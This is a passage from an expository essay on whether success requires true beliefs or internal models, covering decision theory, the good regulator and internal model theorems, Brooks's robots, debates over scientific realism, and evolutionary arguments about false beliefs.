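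An agent with a bad prior can expect to benefit from information but do worse by using it. Suppose a neighbour's forecasts are always right, but you are convinced that they are always wrong. You still think it rains on one morning in five, so you expect the forecasts to reduce your average loss by 0.6. Instead, you carry an umbrella on every dry morning and get soaked on every wet one. Your average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice what it would have been if you had ignored the neighbour. If you had allowed even a small chance that the neighbour was reliable, a few soakings would have changed your mind. But if your credence in the neighbour's reliability was exactly zero, no evidence could raise it, because updating only rescales the credences you already have.

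The theorem also assumes that information is free and takes no effort to think about. Good treated looking through your existing records as another observation, so he justified using everything you already know only when looking it up takes almost no effort. If checking even a perfect forecast would take more than 0.6 worth of trouble, you do better without it.

Good's proof also assumes that looking doesn't change what the acts would lead to. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion plainly false in general and traces the problem to the proof's assumptions. Counterexamples can arise when rivals can see what you know. Suppose you are wearing the suit again, so that getting wet would cost 10, and you buy an umbrella for 1 every morning because you never know the weather. Then you start reading a perfect forecast, and the umbrella seller can see that you have read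 it. If you still want an umbrella, the seller knows that it will rain and charges you just under 10. You pay nothing on dry mornings, but your average cost rises from 1 to nearly 2. The proof's algebra is still valid, but it uses the same utilities on both sides of the comparison, and the seller has changed them.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Philosophers who assign beliefs on the basis of behaviour already accept that several combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same actions. Decision theory makes it possible to say exactly how many. Let p be the true probabilities of the states and u an agent's utilities. Now take any other probabilities q, as long as none of them is zero where p is positive, and define new utilities

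v(act, state) = [p(state) / q(state)] × u(act, state).

When you work out expected utility, each q cancels:

Σ q × v = Σ q × (p/q) × u = Σ p × u.

So every act gets the same score from q and v as it does from p and u.

Suppose Paula has the true credence of 0.2 in rain and the usual umbrella costs, while Quentin has a credence of 0.5. To get Quentin's utilities, we multiply Paula's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in rain and by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in dry weather:

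| | Paula, rain (0.2) | Paula, dry (0.8) | Paula's expected utility | Quentin, rain (0.5) | Quentin, dry (0.5) | Quentin's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | −4 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.0 |

Quentin thinks rain is much more likely than it is, but he minds getting wet less than Paula does and hates carrying an umbrella in the sun. They make the same choice here, and would do so for any other set of acts if we rescaled the utilities in the same way. They would still choose alike if both learned that some states are ruled out, because the differences in their utilities would still cancel the differences in their probabilities for the states that remain. They also put the same value on a perfect forecast.

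This is consistent with Savage's proof that an agent's preferences determine a unique set of credences, because Savage assumed that utility depends only on the outcome. Under that assumption, carrying an umbrella must be equally bad in all weather, which rules Quentin out. The assumption is reasonable for many outcomes, but an agent's choices can't show that it holds.

Quentin gets the best possible results with a false credence if the real costs are Paula's, but he can fall short if we score him by his own utilities. Suppose getting wet would cost Paula 10 and Quentin 4, and both take the umbrella. That is the right choice for Paula's goals, but at the true probability of rain, 0.2, it costs Quentin 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.36 on average, while leaving the umbrella would cost him only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. So a record of good choices is evidence of accurate credences only if we know what the agent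 wants, and the theorems that recover a world model from behaviour, such as those in Nayebi (2026), *What Capable Agents Must Know*, start from fixed goals.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, the usual problem is to hold something steady against disturbance. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that anything that does this successfully must model the system it regulates. They inferred that a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must learn by building models of its environment.

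Their set-up has a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds, and an outcome that depends on both. They call regulation successful when the outcome is as predictable as possible. Their measure of unpredictability is entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

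Suppose it is 5, 10 or 15 degrees outside, and a heater can warm a room by 15, 10 or 5 degrees above that. A regulator that adds 15 degrees when it is 5 outside, 10 when it is 10, and 5 when it is 15 always keeps the room at 20. If a regulator instead sometimes adds 10 and sometimes 5 when it is 10 degrees outside, the room is sometimes at 20 and sometimes at 15. Conant and Ashby point out that we could always lower the entropy of the room's temperature by shifting some probability from one of these responses to the other, to make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal. So an optimal regulator never has two responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes. If it has two that lead to the same outcome, one is unnecessary, and we can drop it to get a regulator with exactly one response to each state of the system.

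Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But a function can give the same response to every state. The best way to keep a cellar at a constant temperature may be to leave the door shut whatever the weather, and by this definition the shut door would be a model of the weather. Nayebi calls this the theorem's classic pitfall, since a constant policy can be good enough when the goal is only one step away.

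The theorem has other gaps. An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad, so a heater that kept a nursery at a steady 50 degrees would count as a perfect regulator. The proof lets the regulator's response depend directly on the state of the system, and doesn't explain how the regulator finds out what that state is. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. They remark that adjusting the definitions could make almost any such claim true, including their title. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people still disagree about whether the paper shows what its title claims.

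Later versions of the theorem close some of the gaps. John Wentworth reworked it for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of the system, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends his version to cases where the outcome depends partly on chance. With imperfect knowledge, the best response depends on the credences that the evidence supports. If two different forecasts leave you with the same credence in rain, the same response is best for both. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by having a belief, though many different credences can still lead to the same response, as in the umbrella example.

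### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought it better for a regulator to act before an error occurs, because one that responds only to errors can never eliminate them. A cow, for example, can regulate its temperature in both ways. It generates more heat after its blood cools, but it also responds when its skin senses icy air, and its temperature then rises without falling first.

Control engineers showed that a regulator can follow or cancel signals if it contains the right kind of model. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham gave this result its standard form in the mid-1970s. Their paper *The Internal Model Principle for Linear Multivariable Regulators* covers linear systems, in which the response is proportional to the input. A regulator that keeps working when the system's properties change slightly must receive feedback from the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of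 the dynamics of the signals it has to follow or cancel.

Cruise control is a simple example. Suppose a hill slows the car by 6 km/h, and each unit of extra throttle restores 1 km/h. A controller that adds 2 units of throttle for each km/h of error will settle at an error of 2 km/h, with 4 units of extra throttle. If it adds 5 units for each km/h, it will settle at an error of 1 km/h. The error can never stay at zero, because the controller would then add no throttle and the hill would slow the car again.

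The remedy is an integrator, which keeps a running total. Every second, it adds half of the current error to the throttle setting. The error falls from 6 to 3 to 1.5 to 0.75 and on towards zero, while the extra throttle approaches 6. If the engine is weak and each unit restores only 0.8 km/h, the extra throttle approaches 7.5 instead, and the error still goes to zero.

The integrator models only one feature of the hill, which is that the slope stays constant. When the error is zero, the integrator's total stays constant too. The total isn't an estimate of the slope, since on the same hill it is 6 with a good engine and 7.5 with a weak one. The controller also has no information about gravity or the road ahead. If the road rolled up and down in regular waves, the integrator would always lag behind, and perfect control would require part of the controller to oscillate at the same rate.

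Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version of the principle for systems of almost any kind. A controller that works by error feedback gets no guidance while the error is zero, but it still has to produce the right output. It must therefore generate that output itself, and its internal states must change in step with whatever it is tracking. With further assumptions about stability and about how the controller is coupled to the outside signal, Wonham proves that the controller contains a faithful copy of the signal's dynamics. He compares this to Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a steamboat by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one in front of him. He grants that the principle captures only a primitive intelligence and leaves learning and real problem-solving open.

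This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because a controller can't meet its conditions with a constant response to a changing signal. But it depends on perfect tracking, which few agents achieve. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that many real controllers violate the assumption that a controller runs on its own while it is on target. If gusts of wind keep pushing the car about, and the driver asks only for a speed within 2 km/h of the set one, the controller has to react to the wind even when the speed is acceptable. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify the usual theorem's assumption that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without it, they can prove only that the controller models the combination of the environment, the car and itself.

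Baltieri and colleagues show that we can nevertheless interpret this kind of model as a kind of belief. They treat all the states of the world that correspond to a given state of the controller as the ones the controller believes are possible. When the controller changes state, this set changes as a careful reasoner's beliefs would. The reasoner is an odd one, though, because it never uses what it observes.

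### Brooks's robots

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* that much intelligent behaviour needs no model of the world. He complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had come to expect an objective model that identified individual things, tracked them over time and matched the world item by item. A later historical essay with the same title quotes this complaint.

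Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. In one robot, the lowest layer steered the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby. The next layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third looked for distant places and steered the robot towards them. No part of the robot held a map of the room, and no central part decided what to do. Brooks thought the world was its own best model, because it is always up to date and the robot can sense it directly.

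Another robot from the same laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed. If someone put a can in its hand, Herbert took it away just as it would a can it had found. It did this without having or needing any belief about where the can had come from.

Brooks also argued from evolution that moving around and reacting to things must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once that part is in place. By his reckoning, life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion more to get from insects to people. This argument is weak because how long evolution took to produce something isn't a good measure of its difficulty. And even if what evolution added after insects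 was simple, it might have been the ability to represent things that aren't there.

The robots are better evidence, but their success still depended on accuracy. If the sonar had shown a clear path where there was a wall, the robot would have driven into the wall. On the broad definition of belief, a sonar reading that guides the wheels may count as a short-lived belief about what is nearby. Brooks objected to critics who thought he was against every kind of representation. His robots did without a stored, general description of the world, which they didn't need because everything that mattered to their tasks was within range of their sensors at the time. A person who has to catch a train tomorrow can't rely only on what they can sense now.

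### A belief for every regulator

Robots like these seem to refute the claim that every good regulator must be a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that gives "model" a different meaning. In this version, an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment and updating them sensibly in response to sensory input.

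A thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 23 degrees. The room warms by a degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by a degree a minute while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the reading gets to 22 and on when it gets to 20. It settles into a cycle of four situations: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. Each situation leads to the next, and all four are within the target range. Virgo and colleagues call a set like this a regulating set, and count an agent as a good regulator if it has one.

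We find the thermostat's beliefs by listing the temperatures that occur with each of its states. "On" occurs with 20 and 21, so an observer can say that a thermostat in this state believes the room is at 20 or 21. "Off" corresponds to a belief that the room is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change much as a person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 20 or 21, and then heated it for a minute, would expect 21 or 22. A reading of 22 would then rule out 21, and the thermostat switches to "off", which allows 22. A reading of 21 would rule out 22, but the thermostat stays "on", which also allows 20. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting, as long as the new belief doesn't exclude anything the evidence leaves open.

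While the thermostat keeps to its cycle, these beliefs are always true, because the observer defined each one as a list of the temperatures that actually occur in that state. Their truth therefore doesn't prove that successful regulators must have true beliefs. In a greenhouse at 30 degrees, the thermostat would be "off", its belief that the room was at 21 or 22 would be false, and it would also be failing to control the temperature.

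The observer also has some freedom. The situation "on at 19" leads into the cycle too and is within the target range, so another observer could include it and say "on" means 19, 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues don't think one of these interpretations has to be the correct one. They think the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the thermostat, though real patterns in the thermostat's behaviour limit what an observer can say. They trace this approach to Dennett.

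The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can assign it only one unchanging belief, that things are within the range of states it can cope with. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects one at a time. The detective's beliefs depend on what the witnesses said, and they must for the work to succeed. Most agents fall in between. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone building a regulator should start by building a model.

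The theorem puts one limit on how vague the beliefs can be. In each of its states, the agent must treat as possible only situations in which its goal is met. If the thermostat has to keep the room between 19 and 23 degrees, its "on" state can't mean that the temperature is anywhere from 10 to 30. But the thermostat needs no beliefs about the time of day or why the room loses heat, unless these affect whether it can keep the temperature in range.

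## Successful science built on false theories: the debate since 1975

People who design engines, unlike thermostats, usually have a theory of heat, and it can be false. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot derived a limit on how much work any engine can get from heat. He thought of heat as caloric, a fluid that runs from hot things to cold ones as water runs down through a mill. Physicists now deny that this fluid exists, but engineers still use Carnot's limit.

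Science is the largest record of people getting results by reasoning about the world. If success on that scale doesn't require true theories, other kinds of success probably don't either.

### Putnam's miracle and Laudan's list

In 1975 Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe directly. He wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". On this reasoning, we conclude that a theory is true or nearly so because it explains and predicts experiments (Stemeroff 2022). If chemists used a theory of atoms to predict thousands of measurements, and nothing like atoms existed, the theory's success would be an extraordinary coincidence.

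The philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered in 1980 that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones work. This explains why the theories in use have good records, but not why a particular theory works or why it goes on to predict things nobody had thought of testing when scientists adopted it.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied to Putnam with historical examples. He counted a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of things and made predictions that experiments confirmed. He listed a dozen theories that met this standard but relied on things we no longer believe exist. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning supposedly released), caloric, and the ether, a medium that supposedly filled space and carried light. The ether theory of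 light even implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found it.

Being right about what exists isn't enough for success either. Most chemists gave up the atomic theory in the eighteenth century because it worked so badly. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move did poorly for about thirty years, while geologists who thought that continents stay put had, in Laudan's view, a successful science.

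Laudan guessed, without giving a count, that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen whose terms don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how Moti Mizrahi tried to improve on this guess by picking 40 theories at random from a collection of 124. Scientists accepted 72 per cent of them, had abandoned 15 per cent and were still debating 12 per cent. But accepted theories can be false, and in a similar sample from 1850 the ether would have been among the accepted theories.

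Even if Laudan's ratio is right, true theories may succeed far more often than false ones. If 20 theories in 1,000 are true and all of them succeed, while 5 per cent of the 980 false ones succeed, then 20 successful theories are true and 49 are false. Success still raises the chance that a theory is true from 2 per cent to 29, so it is good evidence of truth. Peter Lewis argued in 2001 on similar grounds that Laudan's examples don't make success a bad test of truth. The examples do seem to show that success doesn't require a true theory, unless the false theories succeeded because of something they got right.

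### Fresnel's equations without the ether

In the early 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. He took light to be a vibration of the ether, at right angles to the ray. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line standing upright on the glass, and i′ the same angle for the ray inside the glass. If the light vibrates parallel to the surface, the share that the glass reflects is

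sin²(i − i′) / sin²(i + i′).

If it vibrates in the other possible direction, the share is

tan²(i − i′) / tan²(i + i′).

When light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, i′ is about 28 degrees, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the first kind of light and less than 1 per cent of the second. When light arrives at about 56 degrees, the glass reflects none of the second kind. Water behaves similarly, so sunglasses that block the first kind of light remove most of the glare and help anglers see fish.

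We can see what did the predicting by working through the first formula. Let the incoming vibration have size 1, the reflected one size r and the one inside the glass size t, and let n be 1.5, the number that describes how strongly this glass bends light. Fresnel assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, so

1 + r = t.

He also assumed that the surface doesn't create or destroy energy, so

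cos i × (1 − r²) = n × cos i′ × t².

The cosines allow for the slant of the rays, and n appears because he thought that the ether was denser in glass. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

cos i × (1 − r) = n × cos i′ × t,

and solving for r and squaring it gives the first formula.

In the modern theory, light is a wave in the electric and magnetic fields, and there is no ether. Saatsi (2005) derives the same result from the requirement that these fields match along the surface. For the electric field this gives 1 + r = t, and for the magnetic field it gives the equation we just got by dividing. Fresnel's pair of equations is therefore true exactly when the modern pair is.

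Fresnel was wrong that a material substance was moving, and wrong about its density. But something oscillates at right angles to the ray, it matches up at the surface, and the square of its amplitude measures the flow of energy. Saatsi credits Fresnel's success to these properties, which either an ether or a field could have.

Philosophers often describe this as a change from Fresnel's ether to James Clerk Maxwell's field. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, objects that Maxwell and his followers believed in the ether too, and that the claim that they gave it up before Einstein's 1905 papers is indefensible. Belief in the ether had already failed for a different purpose in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's speed through it and found nothing like the effect they expected.

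### Which parts have to be true?

Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos conclude from cases like Fresnel's that only the parts of a theory that contribute to its success need to be true. Peter Vickers proposed a test for finding the parts that don't. An assumption doesn't deserve belief if the derivation needs only a weaker claim that the assumption implies. For example, Fresnel's assumption that the ether moves together at the surface implies that whatever oscillates matches up at the surface, and his derivation needs only the second claim.

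The difficulty is knowing when to stop weakening the assumptions. Vickers himself worried that we could continue until only the equations remained. If we went further and kept only the predictions, "the working parts were true" would just mean that the predictions came true.

Structural realists claim only that a successful theory's equations are right. Henri Poincaré argued in 1900 that Fresnel's equations for light had survived because they expressed real relations between things whose nature we can't know, and John Worrall revived the idea in 1989. Saatsi objects that oscillating at right angles to the ray is a property of light, not just a piece of mathematics.

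A worse problem arises if we take the theory to mean only that unknown things stand in unknown relations that fit the equations. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that some relations will always fit, as long as the observable predictions are right and there are enough things in the world. The claim about hidden structure then adds almost nothing to the predictions.

An equation can also remain predictive without describing how anything works. Francis Galton held that people inherit half of their make-up directly from their parents, a quarter directly from their grandparents, an eighth from their great-grandparents and so on. A historian quoted in Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) says the formula still predicts averages in some populations. But modern geneticists don't consider those fractions an important feature of inheritance.

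Stanford also argues that scientists are bad at telling which parts of their own theories are responsible for the theories' success. Maxwell insisted that energy could not cross space without a material medium to hold it. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not differ. Each thought his assumption was indispensable, but later scientists did without it.

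This is a serious problem for anyone deciding which parts of today's physics to believe, but it matters less to the question of whether success requires truth. Maxwell was wrong about what his theory needed, but that doesn't show the theory would have worked if light had not behaved as its equations describe.

### A success that came from wrong working parts

The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff's work on light is a harder case for realists. In 1882 he derived a formula for the pattern that light makes after passing through a small hole in a screen. According to Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success*, his two main assumptions were that the light in the hole is just as it would be without the screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the solid part.

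These assumptions were essential to the derivation, and they are badly wrong. Kirchhoff's mathematical statement of them is inconsistent. Calculations from Maxwell's equations also show that, for light that vibrates along a narrow slit, the strength of the wave rises and falls across the opening instead of staying constant. Yet Kirchhoff's formula remains in use, and it is extremely accurate when the hole is several wavelengths wide and the measurements are made several wavelengths away from it. In many conditions it is more accurate than two similar theories that are consistent.

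The optics textbook author Geoffrey Brooker found out why. The difference between Kirchhoff's level wave and the real one is close to a regular ripple whose length equals the wavelength of the light. A ripple of that length sends light sideways along the screen, so it makes almost no difference to the pattern in front. Kirchhoff didn't know this. He had plausible physical reasons for his assumptions, but he was lucky that his error had so little effect on the pattern.

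We can't explain this success by saying that the parts of the theory that produced it were true. Saatsi and Vickers suggest that diffraction may be unusual, because many different waves at the hole lead to the same pattern. But they don't think we should assume that such cases are rare, since philosophers have studied only a few examples from the history of science. Accuracy still mattered, because if Kirchhoff had been equally wrong about the width of the hole, he would have predicted the wrong pattern.

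### Steering by an Earth-centred sky

A sailor can find the way home by treating the sky as a sphere that turns around the Earth once a day. The Pole Star is almost directly above the North Pole, so if it is 40 degrees above the horizon, the ship is at a latitude of about 40 degrees north. To reach a port at 35 degrees north, the sailor can go south until the star has dropped to 35 degrees and then turn east or west along that latitude.

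This works because the sailor uses only the directions of the stars. Every star appears in the same direction at the same moment whether the sky turns west or the Earth turns east. The Earth also travels around the Sun, but the stars are so far away that this hardly changes their directions. Even for the nearest star, the shift is less than 1/3,600 of a degree either way, which would throw off a ship's calculated position by less than 30 metres.

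For a sailor navigating by the stars, a small mistake about the position of one star can matter far more than the false belief that the Earth stands still. The Pole Star is a little over half a degree from the true pole, and a sailor who ignores this can misjudge their position by about 70 kilometres.

The false picture also fails outside its range. Someone sending a probe to Mars needs to know how far away Mars is and how it moves, and can't assume that a crystalline sphere is in the way.

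### Approximate truth and useful idealisations

Realists usually say that successful theories are only approximately true, which would allow for small errors. Laudan complained that few of them had defined approximate truth. One definition, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, makes a theory approximately true if it implies many more truths than falsehoods. Laudan pointed out that a theory could meet this definition even if every consequence tested so far were false.

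No false theory can meet this definition. Suppose a theory implies the falsehood "there is an ether". For every truth it implies, such as "glass reflects light", it also implies a false combination, such as "there is an ether and glass reflects light". So it implies at least as many falsehoods as truths. The same argument undermines the idea that science progresses by gaining truths without gaining falsehoods, because each new truth adds a new false combination. Pavel Tichý and David Miller published proofs along these lines in 1974.

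We could instead measure how far a theory's numbers are from the facts, but the result depends on which numbers we choose. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Isaac Newton's theory of gravity accounts for 531 arcseconds of the turning per century (an arcsecond is one 3,600th of a degree). Einstein's theory accounts for the remaining 43. Newton's theory is therefore about 93 per cent right about the turning, and much more accurate about where Mercury will be tonight. But if Einstein is right that gravity is the curvature of space and time, Newton was wrong about what gravity is. Predicting orbits may not even require Newton's law, since some neural networks predict them without having learned it.

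Laudan mentions a definition that would guarantee success, on which a theory is approximately true if all its observable consequences are close to the measured values. He says realists can't use it, because they also want the theory to be right about what we can't observe. An agent whose goals depend only on those measurements needs only a theory that is approximately true in this sense. But the definition makes "successful prediction requires approximate truth" trivially true, so we can't learn from it whether the agent understands why things happen.

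Scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, but it is still accurate enough to predict how the pressure in a bicycle tyre changes on a hot day. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods", and argues that they help us understand because they leave out differences that don't matter for the purpose.

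The cyclist who uses the ideal gas law relies on the belief that it is close enough for tyres. That belief is true, and the cyclist can hold it without believing that molecules take up no room. The same belief about a carbon dioxide fire extinguisher would be false. According to the law, carbon dioxide stays a gas at any pressure, but at room temperature it turns to liquid at a little under 60 times atmospheric pressure. Most of what is inside a full extinguisher is liquid, so anyone who used the law to work out how much it holds would get the wrong answer.

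## Would evolution produce true beliefs? The argument since 1981

Natural selection shaped our eyes, memory and basic habits of inference by spreading whatever traits led to more offspring. We didn't choose them the way an engineer can choose a false model, by looking up the conditions under which it works. The philosopher W. V. Quine found natural selection encouraging because, as he wrote in 1969, creatures that keep drawing the wrong conclusions from experience "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. In 1987 Dennett made the stronger claim that selection guarantees organisms mostly true beliefs.

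Fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave, differs from means-end success, which is how well it gets what it wants. An animal can have either without the other, but the two usually go together if it wants food, safety and mates.

### Better safe than sorry

In 1981 Stich objected that a habit of forming false beliefs can leave an animal with more offspring. As he later put it, "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success". (Researchers have since proved a theorem about perception in the same spirit, called "fitness beats truth".)

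*The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) illustrates the objection with two mice. The jumpy mouse believes a cat is coming whenever anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane, and runs away. The careful mouse believes this only when it sees whiskers and smells cat, so it sometimes fails to notice a cat.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the things that approach a mouse are cats. Running away loses the mouse 1 unit of fitness, and staying put when a cat comes loses it 100. A jumpy mouse that takes everything for a cat and always runs is wrong 95 per cent of the time and loses 1 unit on every occasion. A careful mouse never raises a false alarm but misses 30 per cent of cats. On average, it loses 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 units to the cats it misses and 0.05 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.035 by running from the cats it notices, or about 1.54 in total. The careful mouse therefore does worse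 than the jumpy one, even though it is wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time.

Stich also gave a real example, which Boucher (2020) retells in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*. The researcher John Garcia gave rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them sick with radiation. The rats avoided that taste afterwards. Wild rats presumably fall ill for many reasons unrelated to the last new thing they ate, so perhaps most of the links they draw between a taste and an illness are false. But a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food, and it may die if it eats poison again.

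Dennett replied that circumstances in which selection favours false beliefs are rare. They depend on the size of the losses. If running away meant a loss of 2 instead of 1, the jumpy mouse would lose 2 on every occasion and the careful one only 1.57.

### A mouse can run without believing in the cat

A better reply to Stich uses a third mouse, which has the accurate credence of 0.05 that a cat is coming. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 if it stays and 1 if it runs, so it runs. It should run whenever its credence is above 0.01. This mouse is as safe as the jumpy mouse but has no false beliefs, because its caution is in its threshold for acting. *Mice Managing Mistakes* applies the same reasoning to a mouse that could jump a gap to reach some cheese. The mouse should compare the value of the cheese, weighted by the chance of making it across, with the harm of a fall, weighted by the chance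 of falling. It should not jump simply because success is more likely than failure.

The accurate mouse can also do better than the jumpy one once it has some evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of approaches are passing shadows, and only one shadow in a thousand belongs to a cat. If the mouse stays put when a shadow passes, it loses 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 on average, less than the 1 it loses by running. If it ignores shadows and runs from everything else, it loses 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 on average, less than half of what the jumpy mouse loses.

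This reply fails if keeping and weighing graded credences takes too much brain tissue and time. If that burden outweighed the 0.54 that graded credences save the mouse, it would do better to panic at everything. The reply also fails for an animal that can't have graded credences. If the mouse has only an on-off detector, and its legs move whenever the detector is on, the only way to make the mouse more cautious is to make the detector turn on more easily.

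It is less clear that a mouse like this has a false belief. Its detector goes off when anything approaches, so we could say it represents "something is approaching", which is true every time. To call this a useful error, we need a reason to say it represents a cat. One possible reason is that the detector evolved because of cats, but on a theory that fixes content by the mouse's present behaviour, the detector might not represent a cat.

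False beliefs also cause trouble when an animal uses them for more than one decision. Suppose the mouse has a litter nearby. Moving the litter means a loss of 10, and leaving it there when a cat comes means a loss of 100. A mouse with a credence of 0.05 that there is a cat expects to lose 5 by leaving the litter, so it leaves it. The jumpy mouse's certainty that there is a cat worked well enough for running away, but now it makes the mouse move the litter every time and lose 10, twice the average loss from leaving it.

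In 2001 the philosopher Christopher Stephens modelled animals that have separate beliefs and desires. He concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, though not in all. An exaggerated belief seems to do best when it guides only one kind of decision. If the same belief feeds into decisions with different stakes, and the animal's desires reflect what is at stake in each, no single exaggeration will suit them all.

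### Two ways to be reliable

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reliable". Godfrey-Smith pointed out in the 1990s that it can mean that an animal's beliefs are usually true, or that the animal usually notices when something is the case. Nanay follows him in calling these Cartesian and Jamesian reliability. In symbols, they are P(cat | mouse believes "cat") and P(mouse believes "cat" | cat). The mice differ in both:

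| | Share of its "cat" beliefs that are true | Share of cats it notices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy mouse | 5% | 100% | 1 |
| Careful mouse | 100% | 70% | 1.54 |

Animals with limited brains usually have to trade off forming true beliefs against avoiding false ones. If food is scarce and nothing poisonous resembles it, an animal should try not to miss any. If food is plentiful but has many poisonous lookalikes, it should eat only what it is sure of. The same animal may need to be quick to believe that a predator is present and slow to believe that something is food. Nanay concludes that selection doesn't favour either kind of reliability in every environment.

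An animal can also avoid error by having vague beliefs, and this can be worse than being wrong. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, compare two frogs that live among flies and small pellets. One can't tell flies from pellets, so it believes "that's a fly or a pellet", which is always true, and eats both. The other tries to tell them apart and sometimes gets it wrong.

Suppose that on any occasion there is a 20 per cent chance of a fly and a 30 per cent chance of a pellet. A fly is worth 1 and a pellet costs 2. The frog that is never wrong gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.4 on average. If the other frog misidentifies one fly in ten and one pellet in ten, it gets 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.12. In general, the frog that takes risks does better when

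c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁,

where c is the cost of a pellet, b the benefit of a fly, s₂ and s₁ how often pellets and flies turn up, and e₂ and e₁ the shares of each that it misidentifies. The left side is what it saves by refusing pellets, and the right side is what it loses by refusing flies.

Roche and Sober show that this can hold even for a frog that misjudges 99 per cent of both, if pellets are common and harmful enough. That extreme result depends heavily on which frogs are compared, since both would then do much better by never eating anything. But the ordinary case is convincing, and it counts against the idea that success requires having no false beliefs, though not against accuracy. Roche and Sober also show that if two frogs are deciding between the same possibilities, and each does better by believing the truth about them, the one that never errs does better than one that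 sometimes does.

### Getting the grip right

Nanay thinks selection does favour accuracy in the states that directly guide movement. He argued earlier that these states are not beliefs. His example is an animal that can digest only apples and looks for them by eating whatever is red and round. How readily it should take something for an apple depends on how many poisonous red mushrooms there are. But in any environment it has to get the thing's position, size and weight right to eat at all, because an animal that reaches to the left of everything will starve.

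A single accurate movement can be fatal, as when someone catches a hand grenade, but the same ability to judge where the grenade is would have helped them duck. Nanay's claim is therefore about the ability, not each use of it.

He also argues that the trade-off between the two kinds of reliability disappears here. An animal needs to notice whether an apple is on the left, on the right or straight ahead, and if it registers every position correctly, it can't also register wrong ones. This argument works only if the animal makes no mistakes. Suppose 9,900 apples are straight ahead and 100 are on the left, and the animal gets 95 per cent of each group right. It will judge 495 of the first group and 95 of the second to be on the left, so only 16 per cent of its 590 judgments that an apple is on the left are true. Still, 95 per cent of all its judgments are true, which is probably enough for Nanay's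 purposes.

The fact that some errors do more harm than others is a more serious difficulty, because it applies to movements too. A mouse that jumps slightly too far across a gap lands awkwardly, while one that jumps slightly too short falls in. A mouse might therefore benefit from seeing gaps as a little wider than they are. Psychologists have found that people tend to think approaching objects will reach them sooner than they do, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. An animal could instead judge the distance accurately and add a margin, but selection might favor building the margin into the estimate because that takes fewer resources. Either way, the estimate has to stay close to the facts, because a mouse that saw every gap as three times too wide would never get across.

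### Paul and the tiger

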